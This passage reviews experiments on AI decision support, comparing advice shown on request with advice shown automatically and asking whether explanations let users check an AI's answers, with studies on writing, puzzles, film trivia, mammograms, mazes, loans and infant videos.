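### Requested help can still weaken ownership

In an online experiment, Zhang and colleagues had 176 people write three professional texts of at least 200 words. They wrote an email without AI, a proposal with a button marked "Ask AI", and a cover letter with a button marked "Ask Emma", which presented the AI as a writing coach. Each click produced one suggested sentence in grey, which the writer could accept or ignore.

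Afterwards, participants rated how much each text felt like their own, including how responsible for it and connected to it they felt. On a seven-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Participants also rated the work about 0.9 points easier on another seven-point scale. Around 30% of the words in the AI-assisted texts came from accepted suggestions. People felt the result was less theirs even though they had chosen every request and approved every sentence. The amount of help may matter as well as who starts it. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which high levels of computer assistance lowered people's sense of agency even when the assistance helped them reach their goals.

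Half the participants had supplied a sample of their writing, which the AI used to imitate their style. Their ownership ratings were 0.43 points higher than those of the other participants, even though the AI's share of the words in their text, a crude measure of authorship, was also about five percentage points higher. A risk program that phrased its explanations the way a particular doctor writes might similarly make its reasoning feel like her own.

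The experiment provides little support for the pattern "On-demand initiation preserves agency", because no group received automatic suggestions. Zhang and colleagues note that ownership fell without disappearing, and consider this consistent with the button preserving some agency, but it is equally consistent with the button making no difference. They acknowledge that they did not vary the button and that they paired each kind of help with a different kind of text, so some of the drop could come from the difference between writing an email and writing a proposal or cover letter.

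### Setting a rule instead of asking each time

If agency required users to request help each time, any automatic help would reduce it. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement between automatic and requested help, using Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars aside so that a red car can leave a crowded grid.

The researchers randomly assigned 66 people to three groups of 22. One group had no AI. The second could click a button at any time and say how many moves the AI should make. Before each puzzle, the third chose how long they would have to be inactive before the AI stepped in and how many moves it would then make. Touching a car reset the inactivity timer, and both AI groups could stop the AI partway through. Everyone started each puzzle with $3, lost one cent a second and five cents for every AI move, and received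 a bonus based on what was left.

The button and timer groups made about the same progress, had about the same amount of money left, and used a similar number of AI moves on puzzles where they used any (24.2 with the button, 21.1 with the timer). The timer group rated the AI's helpfulness higher (5.0 out of 7 against 4.1), as well as the quality and sufficiency of its help (4.8 against 3.8). Neither difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.097 and p = 0.063), but both became significant when the researchers adjusted for either how often participants had used help or how far they had got with the puzzles.

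Luo and colleagues also observe that the timer group did not report a loss of agency. One member described the help as "a gentle nudge rather than taking over completely", and several liked deciding when the AI would step in. The questionnaire had no scale for agency, so this finding comes only from what people chose to mention in answers to open questions. One person in the timer group would have preferred a button, while some in the button group wanted the AI to notice when they were struggling. With 44 people in the two AI groups, the study could reliably detect only large differences, so similar results do not establish that the two arrangements are equally good.

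The experiment still weakens the claim that users need to make a request each time. The timer group couldn't choose the exact moment of help but still controlled the conditions for it, and showed no clear sign of minding. The experiment provides little evidence about whether users remain the authors of their judgements, because the AI moved the cars itself instead of giving advice.

### When users don't know they need help

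When users have to request an explanation, they must keep judging whether they need help, which takes attention away from the task, and many never request one. A timer removes the need to decide, and Luo and colleagues suggest that being spared this effort may be why the timer group was more positive.

On-demand help also depends on users being able to tell when they need it. Rush Hour players often can, because they know when they are stuck. People in the button group typically asked for help after an unusually long pause, longer on average than about 92% of their other pauses on the same puzzle. But a doctor who wrongly judges a patient to be low risk may feel no hesitation and so never press the button. Control over timing is then of little use to her, even though the AI could have helped.

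Users might find help harder to refuse when they have asked for it. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) suggests that writers felt freer to reject suggestions they had put no effort into requesting, which may have strengthened their sense of control. The evidence is tentative because requested and unrequested suggestions appeared in the same interface, and writers often could not tell them apart. Reactions also varied. One participant said unsolicited ideas felt as if "my territory was invaded", but appreciated help with phrasing.

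A reply to these objections is that users can set standing rules. Mayer says in *Please Don't Turn Me Off* that people routinely switch advice off altogether, particularly when it is unsolicited, which is already a blunt rule of this kind. Harari and Amir propose finer settings that would let users choose between help only on request, suggestions first, and more independent action, and vary the choice by task. A doctor might learn from an audit, for example, that she tends to underestimate risk in women under 50. She could then have the program show its rating for all such patients after she has recorded her own. This rule would only require her to know which kind of patient she tends to misjudge, so she wouldn't have to notice each mistake as she makes it.

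Rules have weaknesses of their own. A doctor can only write a rule for mistakes she knows she makes, and may forget a rule she set months ago. If the program alerts her only when its rating differs from hers, she can also infer from the absence of an alert that it agrees, which can lead to false confirmation. If the hospital sets one rule for all its doctors, they have no more control over timing than under automatic display, although they can still form their own judgements.

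## Advice on request compared with advice shown automatically

A hospital that installs a risk-rating program can display the rating on every patient's record or show it only when a doctor clicks a button. To find out which leads to better decisions, the hospital could randomly assign doctors to one version or the other. Both versions would need the same ratings and explanations, because differences in wording or accuracy could also affect decisions. Adding a third group without the program would let the hospital check whether either version improves on doctors' unaided decisions.

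The hospital would need to measure more than overreliance. Having to press a button to see the rating may lead doctors to think about the patient first, which could help them notice when the rating is wrong. But doctors may also just see fewer ratings, both right and wrong.

Suppose the program rates 100 patients as high or low risk and is right about 80 of them. A doctor working alone would be right about 70% of the patients, whether or not the program was right about them, but she accepts the program's rating whenever she sees it. Under automatic display, she is right about 80 patients and accepts all 20 errors. Now suppose she has a button and presses it for a random half of the patients:

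- She sees the rating for 50 patients and is right about 40 of them.
- She judges the other 50 alone and is right about 35 of them.
- Her judgement matches 13 of the program's 20 errors: the 10 she saw, and three she made independently.

Her measured overreliance has fallen from 100% to 65% even though she has not thought any harder about any patient, and she is right about five fewer of them.

### Cognitive forcing

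Buçinca and colleagues treat on-demand inference as a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step meant to make users think before they accept an AI's output. The idea comes from medicine, where wrong diagnoses often result from biased reasoning rather than missing knowledge. Medical schools can teach doctors about these biases in advance, but cognitive forcing intervenes while they are making a decision, for example with a checklist, a pause before the diagnosis, or an instruction to rule out an alternative.

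The researchers start from the theory that people think in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. They suggest that users form a general impression of how competent the AI is and follow it out of habit. A forcing step is supposed to interrupt that habit.

The researchers call the button a "light" form of forcing. They expected users to engage with an explanation because the users had asked for it.

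Letting users request advice with a button may reduce their resistance to unsolicited advice. If so, they should reject fewer of the AI's correct inferences, which would lower underreliance. The button may also make users think, in which case overreliance should fall because they accept fewer wrong inferences. Both effects could occur, so a study that measures only one would miss the other.

### The meal experiment

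Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 199. They excluded 49 who often chose ingredients that were not on the plate and 12 who used only designs that the paper does not report.

For each meal, participants chose one of about 10 listed ingredients to remove, then one of about 10 listed replacements. Random guessing would identify the main source of carbohydrate about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

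The simulated AI recognised the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most carbohydrate. Given a plate of chicken, rice and peas, for example, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the peas. People who looked carefully at the picture had a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

Besides immediate display, deciding first and the button, the experiment included three other designs:

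- No AI: participants worked alone.
- Uncertainty: the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, with a note of its confidence when it was unsure.
- Wait: the suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

The researchers classed immediate display and the uncertainty design as "simple" explanation designs, and the button, deciding first and waiting as cognitive forcing designs. Participants answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, with a different design in each block. The AI was wrong on three questions per block.

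| | No AI | Simple explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, participants in the forcing designs were less likely to choose its ingredient and more than three times as likely to find the right ingredient. But people with no AI found the right one far more often than they did. Across both choices, overreliance was 26% with forcing and 30% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

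Overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing as without. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, participants found the carbohydrate source about 72% of the time with simple explanation and about 67% with forcing. This rough calculation suggests that losses when the AI was right offset most of what forcing gained when it was wrong. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by two or three percentage points.

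These results pool three designs, so they do not show the effect of the button alone. The experiment could have measured that effect by comparing the button with immediate display, because the two had identical content and the researchers assigned them at random. However, the paper gives no separate figures for the button and reports only that the designs within each group did not differ significantly.

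The evidence that the three forcing designs worked equally well is weak. The analysis of AI errors covered 663 answers across the five designs with AI, or about 133 answers from 44 people per design. With so few, the researchers could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points between two designs. Overreliance fell by an average of 16 points, but the average would be the same if deciding first and waiting had each lowered it by 24 points and the button had done nothing. People can press the button immediately, whereas the other two designs require a judgement or a 30-second pause. The paper's listed measures do not include how often people pressed the button.

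### Who benefits from forcing

Buçinca and colleagues also used a four-item questionnaire to split participants into halves by need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. They concluded that forcing benefited the higher half more, but the evidence for this depends on the outcome measured.

| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition: simple, then forcing | Low need for cognition: simple, then forcing |
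|---|---|---|
| Got both choices right | 2%, 11% | 3%, 6% |
| Found the carbohydrate source | 8%, 29% | 9%, 26% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77%, 57% | 50%, 37% |

The improvement in getting both choices right and the fall in overreliance were statistically significant only in the high group. But both groups got better at finding the carbohydrate source, by 21 and 17 percentage points. A result that is significant in only one group does not establish that the effects differ, especially with groups this small. These figures also pool the three forcing designs, so they do not show whether a button suits people who enjoy thinking.

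The high group trusted the forcing designs less than simple explanations (3.56 versus 3.89 out of 5) and were less keen to use them often. The low group's ratings did not change significantly. Overall, participants did best when the AI was wrong if they were using the systems they trusted and liked least. A hospital could therefore find that doctors complain about the version that best protects them from errors.

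### Film questions with wrong answers

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested requested and automatic advice in separate studies. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer.

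The advice came from the language model Step 3.5 Flash and was almost always wrong. The researchers chose details that seldom appear in online text so that following the AI would be a poor way to get the right answer.

Study 3 had 843 participants. Some had no AI, and others could request an AI's answer to each question. Study 4 had 853 participants and the same design, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically. In both studies, the researchers also randomly varied whether money was at stake. When it was, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining to answer.

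| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Automatic, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| On request, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers in both studies, yet people got fewer questions right. The AI must therefore have led some people to abandon answers they knew or could have worked out.

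The button made little difference, probably because people pressed it so often. Without stakes, they requested the AI's answer to an average of 5.27 of the six questions, or 88%. With stakes, the average fell to 4.53, or 76%. Most people with a button therefore saw nearly the same advice as those who were shown it automatically.

A rough calculation supports this. It assumes that a requested answer did as much harm as an automatic one, and that people who did not request it did as well as the group without AI. People with the button would then have been right on about 10% of the questions without stakes and about 17% with stakes, close to the actual 11% and 16%. These figures suggest that the button helped only by keeping a few wrong answers off the screen, and that asking for an answer did not make people less likely to believe it.

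Participants lost an average of about 6 cents per question when the AI's answers came on request and 6.5 cents when they appeared automatically. With money at stake but no AI, they lost less than one cent. Gains and losses were equal, so answering made money on average only when a person was more than 50% likely to be right.

Stakes also raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14% when the advice was shown automatically, so participants must have rejected the AI's answer more often. Having a reason to be careful seems to have mattered at least as much as being able to choose whether to see the advice.

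The two studies recruited different people, so a difference in their results might come from the samples instead of how the advice was displayed. This is less of a concern here because the groups without AI gave similar answers in both studies.

Only Study 2, which also showed the AI's answers only on request, measured confidence. Without stakes, average confidence on a 100-point scale was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. With stakes, it was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. Choosing to consult the AI did not make people cautious about its answers, but there is no equivalent figure for answers shown automatically.

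The questions were unusual, and stronger models would have caused less harm. Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about the car a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they often answered the others correctly. If the AI were more accurate, people would often do better to give its answer than to say "I don't know". The researchers did not test whether an AI that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers by as much.

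Putting advice behind a button should make more difference when people press the button less often. In Lu and colleagues' film-review experiment, for example, most participants never asked for a second opinion. Nair and colleagues found that requested help misled people less often than unrequested help, which also suggests that the near-tie in the film questions may not hold for other tasks.

### Chatbots that people can leave closed

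Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied people who could consult a chatbot whenever they liked while answering reasoning questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

The first study had 359 participants. About a third worked alone, and the rest had a chatbot beside each of seven questions. The researchers secretly set the chatbot to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, in random order.

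| | No AI | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer, if they opened it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Answered correctly, whether or not they opened it | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People left the chatbot closed on nearly half the questions, much more often than participants left the button unpressed in the film studies. But they opened it about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong, since they couldn't know which before seeing it. Users can save on-demand advice for cases they find difficult, but they can't use it to avoid the AI's errors unless they know which kinds of case it tends to get wrong.

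When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 14.3 percentage points lower than without it. If the chatbot affected only the questions on which people opened it, the drop on those questions was about 27 points. Choosing to open the chatbot did not protect people from its errors, although leaving it closed did.

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer uncritically. The 79.8% overstates how often this happened, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people are most tempted to give anyway. Some participants probably had that answer in mind already and took the chatbot's matching answer as support, which would be false confirmation.

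Access to the chatbot also improved accuracy, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People with access answered about 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for those working alone. They were also more confident on average (77.0% compared with 65.3%), and confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

In a third study, with 450 people, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers when they opened it, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Because the same participants received both the payments and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Doctors often learn much later, or never, whether a risk rating was right.

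People who used the chatbot no more than once did about as well as people without it. But they also differed from frequent users in other ways. In the second study, frequent users trusted AI more and had a lower need for cognition.

None of Shaw and Nave's participants saw the AI's answers automatically. Shaw argues in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that researchers should give participants a real chatbot they can ignore, because showing them an AI's answer is a different situation. That is good advice for studying how people use chatbots, but an experiment must include both situations to measure how much the difference matters.

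Optional consultation can mislead doctors as well. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians assessed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted it, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. As in Shaw and Nave's experiments, no group saw the suggestions automatically.

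### Marks on mammograms

Designers of detection software for radiologists have faced a similar choice for years. The software can mark suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and either show all the marks or reveal each one only when the radiologist clicks on that location.

Researchers compared advice on request with advice shown automatically in an experiment with nine certified screening radiologists and three residents. Each read the same 200 examinations twice, once with each version of the software. The set included 63 examinations with at least one mass that screening had detected, 17 with a mass that screening had missed, 20 false alarms and 100 normal examinations.

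The researchers scored readers on how well they found and located cancers at low rates of false alarms. The average score was 0.57 without the software and 0.62 when readers clicked to reveal its marks (p = 0.009). The score did not change when the software showed all its marks.

This result favours requests, but the study differed from a direct comparison of a button with automatic display in three ways. Readers in the version with all the marks recorded their findings before switching the marks on, so that version was closer to decide-first. The significance test compared clicking with reading unaided, not with seeing every mark. Clicking also revealed the software's suspicion score for the area, which the conventional marks may not have included.

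The requests also differed. A radiologist who clicks on a spot has already noticed it and wants another view on whether it is dangerous, while a doctor who presses a button for a patient's overall risk may have no particular question in mind. The radiologist's question is also narrow, so the answer reveals little about the rest of the image. But clicking cannot reveal a cancer in a place the radiologist never thought to check, and automatic marks are meant to prevent such misses.

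An earlier experiment suggests that requesting advice need not take long. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010), readers found 34.8% of cancers when they could click to reveal marks, compared with 25.1% unaided, at false-alarm rates below 10%. They averaged 85.9 seconds per case with the software and 84.7 seconds without it. This experiment did not include automatic marks. Both experiments used software that is now more than a decade old, and radiologists might respond differently to marks from a more accurate system.

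### Requests for the explanation alone

All these experiments tested letting people request the AI's inference, which sometimes came with reasons. To find out whether it works better to provide only the explanation on request, researchers would show everyone the inference and randomly assign people to see the explanation automatically or when they ask for it.

*Navigating Transparency* (Papenkordt, 2024) examines on-demand explanations for non-experts. Cau and Spano compared four types of explanation, but all four were on demand, so their results are not evidence for or against showing explanations only on request.

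The table lists the main comparisons.

| Study | What people requested | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Inference and explanation together | Three forcing designs, including a button, against immediate display | Overreliance 48% against 64%; no separate result for the button |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Inference, almost always wrong | Request and automatic display, in separate studies | Without stakes, "I don't know" fell to 2% on request and 1% automatically |
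| Shaw and Nave | A chatbot's answer | Optional chatbot against no AI | Accuracy rose when the chatbot was right and fell when it was wrong |
| NEJM Clinician | ChatGPT's suggestions | Optional flawed suggestions against optional error-free ones | Lower diagnostic scores with flawed suggestions |
| Mammogram experiment with 12 readers | The software's mark at one location | Clicking for marks; all marks after a first reading; no software | Scores of 0.62 with clicking and 0.57 unaided; no change with all marks |

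## Using an explanation to check the AI's answer

People often open an explanation because they want to know whether the AI is right. Finding that out is verification. It is harder than judging whether the answer sounds plausible, because wrong answers can sound plausible too. When the answer is on the screen and the reasons are behind a button, verification takes four steps:

1. The user suspects that the answer may be wrong.
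2. The user opens the explanation and reads it.
3. The user compares it with something they know, or can see, independently of the AI.
4. The user accepts or rejects the answer.

How well a user can check an AI's answer this way depends heavily on the explanation. For example, one program might pick which of four exits leads out of a maze and explain its choice with a line drawn from the start to that exit. Another might predict whether a loan applicant will repay and explain its prediction with a list of feature weights, in which a good credit history counts strongly towards repayment, income counts slightly towards it, and loan size counts slightly against it.

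### Where each step can fail

In both tasks, people can't rely on suspicion to tell them when the AI is wrong. A loan officer who already likes an applicant has no reason to question a prediction of repayment, and in the film-review experiment people asked for a second opinion barely more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Someone solving a maze can check every line whether or not they suspect an error, if each check takes only a few seconds.

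Opening the explanation helps only if the user reads it closely. The officer may see "credit history" at the top of the list, feel reassured and stop reading. The person with the maze may follow the line too quickly and miss the one place where it crosses a wall.

The two tasks differ most at the comparison step. The walls of the maze are on the screen and don't depend on the AI's answer. If the line runs between them all the way to the exit, the answer is right. The officer has nothing like this to check against. Suppose two applicants fill in identical forms, but one will repay and the other will default. The program gives both the same prediction and the same weights, so it is right about one and wrong about the other, and the weights can't show which. The officer can judge whether the weights look sensible, but they can look sensible even when the prediction is wrong.

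Weights are more useful to an officer who has information the program lacks, such as the real reason for the employment gap in Chan's experiment. They can also expose a plainly faulty model, like the one that sorted messages by the word "Posting". The officer then has reason to distrust the prediction, although it may still be correct.

Rejecting the AI's answer does not give the user a better one. If the line crosses a wall, that route fails, but another route might reach the same exit, and the user still has to find the way out. The officer has only two options, so rejecting "will repay" means predicting default. If the program is right about 80% of applicants, and odd-looking weights are no more common among its errors than among its correct predictions, an officer who overrules it whenever the weights look odd will be wrong about 80% of those applicants.

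### Fok and Weld's thesis

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) generalises from this difference, claiming that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. It compares the maze to NP-complete puzzles, whose solutions can be very slow to find but are quick to check. One such puzzle asks whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. The AI can do what may be a very long search for a colouring, and the person can then check the result by looking at each link once.

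If an explanation lets a person verify the AI's answer, the two could do better together than either would alone, even if the AI is the weaker of the two, because the person can keep its correct answers and discard the rest. Fok and Weld applied this standard to 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. They judged that 24 used explanations that did not allow verification, mostly feature weights. In 21 of the 24, the team did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three it did, but so did teams that saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In all five comparisons where the explanation allowed verification, the team did better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

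The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The five successes also came from mazes and question answering, where a correct answer already exists and people can often recognise it, so the task may have contributed as much to the benefit as the explanation did. Fok and Weld accept that in most tasks, no kind of explanation makes the answer easy to verify. For example, a doctor can check whether the blood pressure in a patient's record is right, but cannot yet check a prediction that the patient will have a heart attack in eight years.

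### The effort of checking

People may not check an answer even when they could. Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose maze experiments were one of the five successes, treat overreliance as a choice about effort. A user can accept the AI's answer, solve the problem alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. People weigh the effort of each option against what a correct answer is worth to them. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as the task itself.

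The researchers tested this with a simulated AI that was right about 80% of mazes. Its path crossed a wall whenever its answer was wrong. They varied the effort and the reward in several ways:

- They changed the size of the maze. Among 340 people, a highlighted path made no clear difference on grids of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it lowered overreliance on grids of 50 by 50. They had expected a drop on the middle size too.
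- They replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". People then followed wrong answers more often than they did with the highlighted path, and about as often as with no explanation.
- They turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody followed a wrong answer, although only 15 people used this version.
- They raised the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents, in an experiment with 114 people. Overreliance fell.

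The bonus might matter because few people would trace a path across 2,500 squares at the lower rate. If the AI is wrong about one maze in five, catching and correcting every error earns an average of 0.2 cents per maze at that rate and 10 cents at the higher one.

These mazes are close to a best case for using an explanation to check an AI's answer. Participants practised beforehand with feedback on their answers, and every wrong AI answer came with a visibly broken path. The path also appeared automatically, so participants didn't have to decide whether to ask for it.

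### The average gain from adding explanations

Both accounts imply that most explanations will add little to the AI's answer, because they do not make it easy to check. Later evidence fits this. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories. Across 4,589 participants, people who saw the AI's answers with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people working alone, enough to lift an average performer to about the 70th percentile of the unaided group.

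Nearly all of this gain seems to come from the AI's answers. Among 7,706 participants, adding explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations compared with showing the answers alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). That would lift an average performer to about the 54th percentile. In a study where people's accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, it would add about one point.

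Even this small gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05 in those with the lowest, where it was not statistically significant. The gain did not differ significantly between explanations that used feature weights, counterfactuals or similar cases. Haag compared types of explanation but did not compare how easily users could check an answer with them, so the result is compatible with Fok and Weld's thesis but does not test it directly.

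### What people read

Explanations may help less than expected partly because people skim them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 283 people predicted whether university students would finish their degrees or drop out. They chose first, then saw the AI's prediction and chose again. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, which showed feature weights as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text. People took a median of 5.9 seconds to make the second choice, and less than five seconds in 44.8% of cases.

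The researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the option that went against both the data and the AI. Of those who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it. They may still have read other explanations, because this case was the easiest in the set and the AI agreed with what they had already chosen. Across the experiment, people spent only 54% as long on their second choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, which makes it harder to notice when both they and the AI are wrong.

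When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but reading for longer did not reliably improve it. Participants took about four times as long over their second choice with a text explanation as with none, and they were also more likely to switch. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who saw text switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. This breakdown was exploratory, but it suggests that the text persuaded them without helping them spot errors.

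Professionals might read more carefully when a patient's life is at stake. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tested 19 intensive care doctors in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin as the patient. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI's recommended doses, some of them unsafe, along with four explanations. The doctors could then change their prescriptions. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

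The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra looks went to the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small study. The doctors apparently noticed a problem with the dose, but there is no clear sign that they turned to the explanations to find out more.

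The doctors nevertheless rated the explanations as useful, giving them 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. How useful a doctor found each type of explanation did not correlate with how much that doctor looked at it. A hospital that surveys its staff about an explanation feature could get enthusiastic answers from people who hardly use it.

### Output that experts can compare with their own judgement

An expert can sometimes check the AI's answer against the patient without knowing how the AI reached it. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed a program to predict cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from three-minute videos of infants. The developers assumed that clinicians would want to know how the model worked. They asked the clinicians what explanations they needed but got no useful answer,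 so the developers gave them only the risk score and watched what happened.

The program gave the first infant a score of 1%. The clinicians agreed, and nobody asked for more information. The second infant also scored 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them, Hanne, asked to see what the model had detected in the video. The developers then built a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second stretch. When the graph rose near the end of the third infant's video, Hanne and a colleague replayed that part and saw a clenched fist. They judged that it meant little without other signs. "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees," Hanne said.

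The graph shows clinicians where to look in the video but gives no reasons for the model's answer. The video supplies the independent evidence that feature weights lack. But the comparison depends on what clinicians can see. If the model has detected a pattern too subtle for them to see, they may wrongly dismiss it, and if it has missed a sign, the graph may lead them away from the part of the video where the sign appears.

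The program gave the eighth infant a score of 76%, while the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment, in which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to watch the child more closely. That may have been wise, but the study covered only nine infants and three clinicians, and it examined whether clinicians trusted and used the program, not whether their diagnoses improved.

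### Asking for explanations in conversation

If one explanation doesn't answer the user's question, a system could offer several and let the user choose. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested this with 306 people who each judged 10 loan applications. Participants decided alone first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. The AI was correct on 70% of the applications.

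One group saw no explanations. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation under separate tabs, including feature weights and the smallest change that would reverse the AI's answer. Two groups got the same explanations from a scripted chat assistant, and in one of these groups, the assistant steered the conversation towards the features the participant had relied on. A fifth group, which the researchers added as a follow-up, could type any question to an assistant built on the language model GPT-4.

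| | No explanations | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Chat about the user's own reasons | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched when wrong at first and the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Held firm when right at first and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
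| Average time for the study | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 52 minutes | 45 minutes | 62 minutes |

People with explanations followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Participants with the language model spent almost three times as long as those without explanations, yet when the AI contradicted a correct first judgement, they kept it only 11% of the time. The features they named as most important also matched the AI's feature weights less closely than those named by the other groups with explanations.

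He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Asking questions and getting fluent replies may feel like checking, even when nothing in the replies could reveal an error. A chat window made it no easier than a dashboard did to verify whether a loan applicant would repay.

The result is a reason for caution about letting users explore explanations, but it does not show that requesting explanations causes overreliance, because no group received the same explanations automatically. Participants in the chat groups also had to view at least two kinds of explanation before moving on, so they could choose what to ask but not whether to ask. The AI was wrong about only three of the 10 applications, so each participant had few chances to resist an error.

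### Persuasive reasons and checkable evidence

Chat assistants combine conversation with well-written prose, and the prose alone may increase users' reliance on them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either students' results or adults' incomes. Some saw only a language model's prediction, while others also saw its written reasons in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The reasons appeared one word at a time, and participants could not answer until the text finished, which made the reasons harder to skip.

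None of the explanation styles significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they saw neutral reasons than when they saw the prediction alone, and in an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. Extreme persuasion did not raise reliance further, perhaps because people found it unconvincing, but it slowed their decisions. Even neutrally worded explanations may therefore increase overreliance.

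Evidence can be more useful to the user than reasons. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims, each with a figure for how certain the AI was. Participants could click to see two documents that the AI had used. Some also saw written reasons for the verdict, or for the AI's level of certainty. For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and recommending more research.

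Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had the AI's written reasons to read, but turned to them when those reasons seemed weak or flawed. The more participants trusted the AI, the more they tended to use its reasons rather than the documents. People who are least likely to question the AI can therefore end up relying on a fluent explanation instead of the evidence.

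In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked participants to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit. Participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, so for the main experiment the researchers changed the question and allowed five minutes per claim. When the evidence is easy enough to check, users may have little need for the AI's answer, except as a pointer to what they should read.

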